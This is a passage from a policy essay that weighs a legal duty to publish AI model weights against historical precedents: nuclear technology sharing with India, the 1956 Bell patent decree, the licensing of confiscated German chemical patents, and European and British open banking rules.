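Miller's explanation supports the main defence of Atoms for Peace, that suppliers gave technology in exchange for inspection and influence. A country with an energy programme buys equipment abroad, employs known scientists and usually accepts inspectors, so outsiders are more likely to notice a weapons programme alongside it. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, since 31 countries operate nuclear power stations but only twelve make fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor. As early as 1957, an American government report argued that leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would help make safeguards generally acceptable.

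Defenders add that refusing to share might have produced programmes that nobody could inspect. Iraq, for example, secretly acquired enrichment technology after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq was probably a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme. Miller also cites research showing that most countries that developed enrichment centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

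This defence is stronger for the 1970s than for the 1950s. The influence Miller describes came from inspectors, the treaty and coordinated suppliers, and Canada had none of these when it promised India a reactor in 1956. Some countries would probably have built reactors anyway, or bought them from the Soviet Union, but nobody can say how many, or how much later they would have done so. When Canada set stricter terms in 1963 and 1966, India accepted inspection to get a reactor. Canada might have obtained the same terms for CIRUS if it had asked, although India had more alternatives if it was willing to buy from the Soviet Union.

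The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the defence some support. Fuhrmann notes that no country acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member. But North Korea joined, received civil nuclear help and left in 2003, three years before its first test. Countries that never wanted a bomb were also the most willing to sign, so the treaty can't explain all of their restraint.

### Reactors, knowledge and model weights

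The late safeguards on nuclear technology worked as well as they did partly because a bomb needs material that inspectors can count. A reactor like CIRUS makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces in a day. At 40 megawatts, running 70 per cent of the time, it makes

40 × 0.7 × 365 ≈ 10,000 grams a year,

or about 10 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors who know how much fuel went in and how long the reactor ran can estimate how much plutonium there should be and look for a shortage. Model weights allow no such accounting. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so nothing goes missing.

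Nuclear knowledge is a closer comparison to published model weights. Fuhrmann counted all past agreements in his measure because a supplier can't take back what it has taught. Israel's raid destroyed Iraq's reactor, but Iraq's scientists kept what they had learned from France and other suppliers. No government could have made the Geneva papers secret again after 1955. Published weights can't be taken back either, and they take less skill to use because a user can run a model without understanding how it works.

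Someone who had read every Geneva paper still needed uranium, a reactor and a reprocessing plant to make plutonium, so governments could release the science and still control the material. How far this applies to AI depends on the danger. A person who wants to use an open-weight model to make a biological weapon still needs a laboratory and supplies, and screening orders for synthetic DNA works somewhat like the control of plutonium. A cyberattack needs little more than the model, a computer and a connection to the target. Large models need many specialised chips, which are scarce and countable, but chip controls could not stop people running small models at home.

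The Indian case suggests that, under a release duty, conditions added after publication would have little effect on copies people already hold. Canada had unusually strong leverage in 1974 because it knew exactly who had the reactor, and India wanted more fuel, parts and technical help. Canada still could not obtain a promise about past supplies. A developer that has published weights usually has much less leverage over the people who hold them. It could make access to its newer hosted models depend on how a customer uses the older open ones, much as the 1978 American law made future exports depend on opening existing facilities to inspection. This might influence a bank or a hospital, but it would not reach an anonymous user, and a competitor could replace the developer as France replaced the United States at Tarapur.

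A licence that forbids harmful uses has much the same weakness as India's promise about CIRUS, because it relies on the user's word and on an agreed meaning of the forbidden use. Hosted access is closer to the Rajasthan agreements, since the provider can check how the model is used. The provider can also change the terms later for every customer, which Canada could not do for a reactor it had already delivered.

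Nuclear suppliers also had much more time to correct their mistakes than AI developers who publish model weights. India took 18 years to get from the CIRUS agreement to a nuclear test, and during that time other countries set up the IAEA, wrote its inspection rules and negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By contrast, anyone with suitable computers can use a model's weights on the day they are published.

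## Compelled access to patents and bank data

Nuclear suppliers shared their technology by choice. A release duty would be closer to cases where governments have forced private companies to share valuable property with others, including competitors. Economists have measured the effects of forced sharing for patents, and European regulators have required similar access to bank data since 2018.

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from using an invention for a limited time (17 years in the United States for most of the twentieth century). In return, the inventor must publish a description of it. With a compulsory licence, the government makes the owner let others use the invention, either free or for a fee called a royalty. This removes a legal barrier but reveals no secret, because the description is already public. Publishing a model's weights would remove a legal barrier and also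 reveal a secret.

### The Bell decree of 1956

In the 1950s AT&T's Bell System controlled 98 per cent of American long-distance telephone facilities. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made more than 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of the system, accusing Bell of shutting out competitors, partly by refusing to license its patents. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the separation. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce.

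Under the decree, Bell had to license every patent issued before that date free of charge to any applicant except RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with Bell. The rule covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents in force, and more than half of them were mainly useful outside telecommunications. Bell had previously charged 1 to 6 per cent of a product's sale price, with a discount for companies that offered their own patents in exchange. It could charge reasonable royalties for later patents, but it could not refuse a licence. The decree also barred Bell from any business other than telecommunications.

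*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used citations to measure how much other inventors built on the freed patents, since a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on. The study compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents held by other owners, matched by year, field and number of citations received by 1949. Until 1954, inventors cited the two groups at about the same rate. In 1955, when word of the coming settlement had begun to spread, other companies started to cite Bell's patents more.

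Without the decree, each Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. It received 0.020 more than that:

0.020 / 0.115 ≈ 17 per cent

If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree led to about 940 additional citations over six years. Watzinger and colleagues value the inventions behind those citations at up to $5.7 billion, but this assumes that none of the inventions would have existed without the decree.

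Young, small companies and individual inventors gained most. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for everyone else. A large company could already get a licence by offering Bell some of its own patents, but a start-up had few or none to offer.

The companies that the decree left out did not cite Bell's technology more often, as they probably would have if it had simply become more popular in 1955. The evidence that the decree caused the increase is therefore fairly strong, although citations are only a rough measure of useful invention.

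### Why telephone makers gained little

Almost all the additional citations came from patents unrelated to telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report the same pattern in the journal version of the study.

After 1956 any company could use Bell's patents for free to build telephones, but it had hardly anyone to sell them to. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that other companies had made. One witness told Congress that the right to make a product was "rather a useless thing" without a market for it. Bell's ban lasted until the *Carterfone* decision in 1968, and a second antitrust case broke up the Bell System in the 1980s.

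A later case suggests that Bell's control of the customers made the difference. In 1975 an antitrust case forced Xerox, which had a monopoly on plain-paper copiers, to license all its copier patents. The economist Mamrak found that other firms then patented more within the copier industry itself. Most of the increase came from Japanese competitors, which developed smaller desktop machines. An office could buy its copier from anyone, whereas Bell was both the main seller and the main buyer of telephone equipment.

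### Bell's training for transistor makers

Bell had opened up its most important invention four years before the decree. In 1952, with the lawsuit still pending, it offered any company a licence to its transistor patents for an advance payment of $25,000, which counted towards later royalties. That April, Bell trained more than 100 people from 40 companies in the technology over nine days and took them to a Western Electric factory, and 30 companies then took a licence. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, started out with transistors on one of Bell's courses. Sony, then small and struggling, took a licence in 1953 and was selling a pocket radio within four years.

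Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (2021) that the number of patents building on the transistor jumped after 1952. Inventors who had attended the training increased their work on the transistor most, relative to how much they usually patented. But most of the additional patents came from people who had not attended, so the licences mattered as well as the training.

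Lower royalties seem to have mattered much less. When Bell's charge for the transistor patents fell to zero in 1956, inventors did not start building on them much faster. This is encouraging for an access duty that lets the provider charge, because a right to buy at a published price may achieve most of what free access would. But the evidence comes from one exceptional invention, and the buyers were companies that could afford $25,000, about $220,000 in 2010s dollars.

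### German chemical patents in the United States

An earlier case shows how long it can take to make use of someone else's invention. Before the First World War, German firms dominated the more complex parts of chemistry and held many American patents. In November 1918, a week before the armistice, Congress amended the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed them to American firms at below-market prices, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Firms took licences for 727 of the more than 4,500 confiscated chemical patents.

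In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) tested whether such licensing led Americans to invent more. The US patent office divides chemistry into narrow subclasses. Moser and Voena studied 7,248 of them, of which 336 contained at least one licensed patent. They compared the change in the number of patents granted to American inventors in those 336 subclasses with the change in the others. Tariffs and better scientific education helped the whole chemical industry, so they should not explain a difference between subclasses.

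American inventors received 0.151 more patents a year in each subclass with a licence, an increase of nearly a quarter over the average subclass's 0.619 a year. Moser and Voena summarise the effect as 20 per cent.

American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have picked subjects that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the analysis using the number of patents available to license rather than the number licensed, and still found an increase. French inventors, who could not get these licences, showed no similar increase in the same subclasses.

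The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. American chemists at first lacked the skill to use what they had licensed. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent and failed. The German company BASF had omitted critical details of the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, from its patent application, and American firms needed almost a decade to reproduce it. Chemists gained skill with practice. At the chemical company Du Pont, patents it had licensed itself had about four times as much effect on its inventions as patents licensed by other firms.

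### The incentive to make new inventions

These results show what other people did with existing inventions. Opponents of a release duty can reply that the results reveal little about whether a company will keep inventing if it expects to have to share its inventions. There is also some evidence about the inventions' owners.

Bell did not cut its research after the decree. Bell Labs had 6,000 employees in 1950, 10,000 in 1955 and 12,000 in 1960, and the company patented only slightly less than one would expect from the growth of other companies in its fields. It shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business the decree left open to it. But Bell was unusual. Regulators set its prices to give it a fixed return, so it lost little by sharing its patents, and it could still charge for new ones. Watzinger and colleagues write that it would be surprising if other companies reacted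 as mildly.

The German firms are a better test, because they had no guaranteed return. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) found that invention in Germany rose by 28 per cent in the fields where the United States had licensed German patents. A Cato Institute research brief on the same work, with the same title, adds that firms whose patents had been licensed applied for 0.42 more patents a year in those fields than other German firms did, compared with an earlier average of 0.46. The increase was largest where there had been little competition, which suggests that the firms invented more to stay ahead of new rivals.

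Both cases are limited as evidence about AI because the government took inventions that already existed, and did so only once. On average, the patents freed by the 1956 decree had already given Bell more than nine of their 17 years of protection. The German firms lost their American patents in a war and could expect to profit from new ones after it. A release duty would apply to every new AI model, and developers would know this before they paid to train one.

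An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $300 million a month, after running costs, for ten months until newer models replace it, giving the developer a profit of $1 billion. If the government forced the developer to publish only the models it had already built, it could still expect the same profit from its next model. Now suppose the law requires the developer to publish every model after four months, and competition from other hosts then cuts income to $100 million a month. The next model would earn 4 × 300 + 6 × 100 = $1,800 million, which is less than it cost, so the developer would not build it. If publication came after six months, the model would earn $2,200 million and the developer would still make a profit of $200 million.

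The patent studies therefore give good reason to think that publishing older models would help other firms and do little damage to investment. They give much weaker support for a duty to publish a model while it is still earning most of its income.

The decree against Bell freed only patents issued before it took effect. From the first half of 1955, Bell's pending applications became less likely than other companies' to reach publication. Watzinger and colleagues interpret this as deliberate delay, which would have reduced what Bell had to share. Similarly, if a duty to release a model began when the model went on sale, a laboratory could keep its best model for its own use or for a few private customers and sell a weaker one to the public.

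### Open banking in the European Union

Open banking gives other firms access to the data a bank holds on its customers. A competitor that could see what customers earn and spend might offer them a cheaper loan or a budgeting app. From 13 January 2018, the EU's second payment services directive (PSD2) required banks to let other firms read a customer's account or start a payment from it, with the customer's permission.

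The detailed security rules took effect 20 months later, on 14 September 2019. They covered how a customer proves their identity and how the other firm communicates securely with the bank. The European Commission said companies needed the time to upgrade their security systems, according to Finextra's *Commission sets deadline for banks to meet new payment standards*.

In the meantime, many firms relied on screen scraping. The customer gives the firm their online banking password, and the firm's software logs in and copies what is on the screen. The bank may be unable to tell the software from the customer, and the software has access to everything the customer can see. According to the law firm Elvinger Hoss' *Opinion of the EBA on transition from PSD1 to PSD2*, firms could keep doing this during the interval without meeting some of the directive's security requirements. The European Banking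 Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, advised national regulators to encourage everyone to comply early.

The Commission and the banks disagreed even on when screen scraping had to end. The Commission held that it could continue until September 2019, according to Wired-Gov's *European Commission adopts EBA/RTS*. The European Banking Federation, the banks' association, wrote in *The RTS to become directly applicable 18 months after its entry* that the directive ruled out screen scraping from January 2018, unless a bank's secure interface was not working properly. EBA (2018) acknowledged that companies and national regulators were still asking for clarification in June 2018, five months after access became a legal right.

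The documented result of opening access before the security rules applied is therefore confusion. Sharing passwords with outside firms creates a risk of fraud, but reliable figures on how much fraud it caused in those 20 months are hard to find. Screen scraping was also common before the directive, so some of that fraud would have happened anyway.

The final rules also addressed the problem that a bank has little reason to build a good connection for its competitors. A bank with a working interface could get an exemption from providing a backup route. If the interface then fell below standard for more than two weeks in a row, the regulator could withdraw the exemption and make the bank provide the backup within two months.

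### The British order of 2017

The United Kingdom, then still in the EU, applied the directive too, but its competition regulator went further. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had found several competition problems in retail banking. In February 2017 it gave the nine largest providers of current accounts a year to build a common interface for sharing the data, according to Finextra's *CMA issues final order on Open Banking* (2017). Financial start-ups complained that the order was too weak to loosen the big banks' hold on the market.

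The nine banks also had to create and pay for a new organisation to write and maintain the technical standards and let anyone use them for free, according to the CMA's *Roadmap Completion Decision*. An independent trustee was in charge of carrying out the plan. The EU's security rules were still in draft, and the CMA told the organisation to work from the draft if necessary and adjust the standard later, Out-Law reported. British banks and start-ups therefore had a common format when the right of access began, while the EU had left much of the detail open.

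The banks were still slow to comply. In April 2019 the CMA issued formal directions to five of the nine for missing deadlines, mainly on mobile apps, according to OBIE's *CMA Issues Directions to 5 Banks* (2019). The new organisation also had problems, and the CMA strengthened the organisation's governance in 2021 after an independent investigation. Six of the nine banks had met every requirement by January 2023, almost six years after the order, according to the CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*.

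Use of open banking has grown steadily. FF News' *Open Banking passes the 5 million users milestone* (2022) reported more than 5 million active users in January 2022. Open Banking Limited (2026), the organisation that now runs the standards, counted 16.56 million in November 2025. Customers made 32.93 million open banking payments that month and 40.16 million in June 2026, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK Open Banking passes billion payments & 100bn API calls*. The user figures overstate the number of people. Open Banking Limited's *Open banking in 2025* explains that it counts connections to each brand, so someone who uses three apps counts three times.

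These figures show that people use the system, but not that it is safe or saves them money. When the CMA issued the order, it forecast that its whole package of banking reforms would save overdraft users an average of £180 a year and other account holders £92. A fair test of safety would compare fraud on open-banking payments with fraud on ordinary transfers, but reliable figures for that are scarce. It is also unclear how much of the growth came from the order, because the directive applied in Britain too and comparable figures for the rest of Europe are hard to find.

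### Patents, bank data and model weights

Compelled sharing seems to have worked best when the law defined exactly what the owner had to share, the recipients could use it, the owner controlled nothing else they needed, and any private information moved through a secure channel. The table shows how far each case met these conditions.

| Condition | Bell patents | German patents | British bank data |
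|---|---|---|---|
| Defined object | Patents issued before a fixed date | Confiscated patents | Account data in a common format |
| Able recipients | Yes, especially in electronics | Only after years of practice | Yes, once the interface worked |
| No other bottleneck | Not in telephones, where Bell controlled the buyers | Missing know-how | Slow work by some banks |
| Safe transfer | Not needed, patents were public | Not needed, patents were public | Common standard and a body to run it |

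A file of weights is easy to define, but "the model" is not, because a laboratory keeps many versions of it. A laboratory that wanted to share as little as possible could publish an early version without the final training that makes the model useful. A law could prevent this by requiring the exact version that customers were using on a given day, with an auditor to check that the published file matches it.

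Recipients could use weights much sooner than American chemists could use German patents, so both the benefits and the misuse would come quickly. Learning to build a better model would take longer. Weights don't show how the developer chose its data or ran the training, so a company that wanted to compete at the frontier would need the kind of teaching that Bell gave transistor makers.

Computing power is the most obvious remaining bottleneck. A start-up that wants to build a medical or legal product on a published model can rent the chips it needs, much like the electronics firms that gained from Bell's patents could use them to build their products. For a company that wants to train a rival frontier model, free access to the technology may not be enough, as it was not for the telephone makers. The comparison is imperfect, since anyone who can pay can buy computing power, while Bell would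 not have connected another company's telephone at any price. A closer equivalent to Bell would be a company that owns a widely used office program or phone system and builds only its own model into it. Publishing weights would not change that, but the neutrality rules that some researchers propose for hosted models might, if legislators extended them to such products.

Model weights differ from bank data mainly in how they are transferred. In open banking, every request goes through the bank's servers, so the bank can check which firm is asking and whether the customer has agreed. A regulator can also remove a dishonest firm from the system. None of these controls is possible with published weights, and most people who download them are anonymous. The Chemical Foundation, by contrast, knew the identities of the 326 American firms that licensed the German patents.

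Open banking is therefore a precedent for requiring hosted access to models, not their release. A similar order for AI could make the largest developers pay for a common way to connect to their models, a shared vetting procedure and an independent body to run both. It would also need to protect people who never agreed to the access, which open banking does not do. A customer who shares bank data mostly puts their own money at risk and can refuse, but the victim of a cyberattack has no say in who gets access to the model used in it. Legislators should also expect developers to comply slowly. If an access duty took as long to carry out as the British open banking order did, several generations of models would be superseded before every developer complied.
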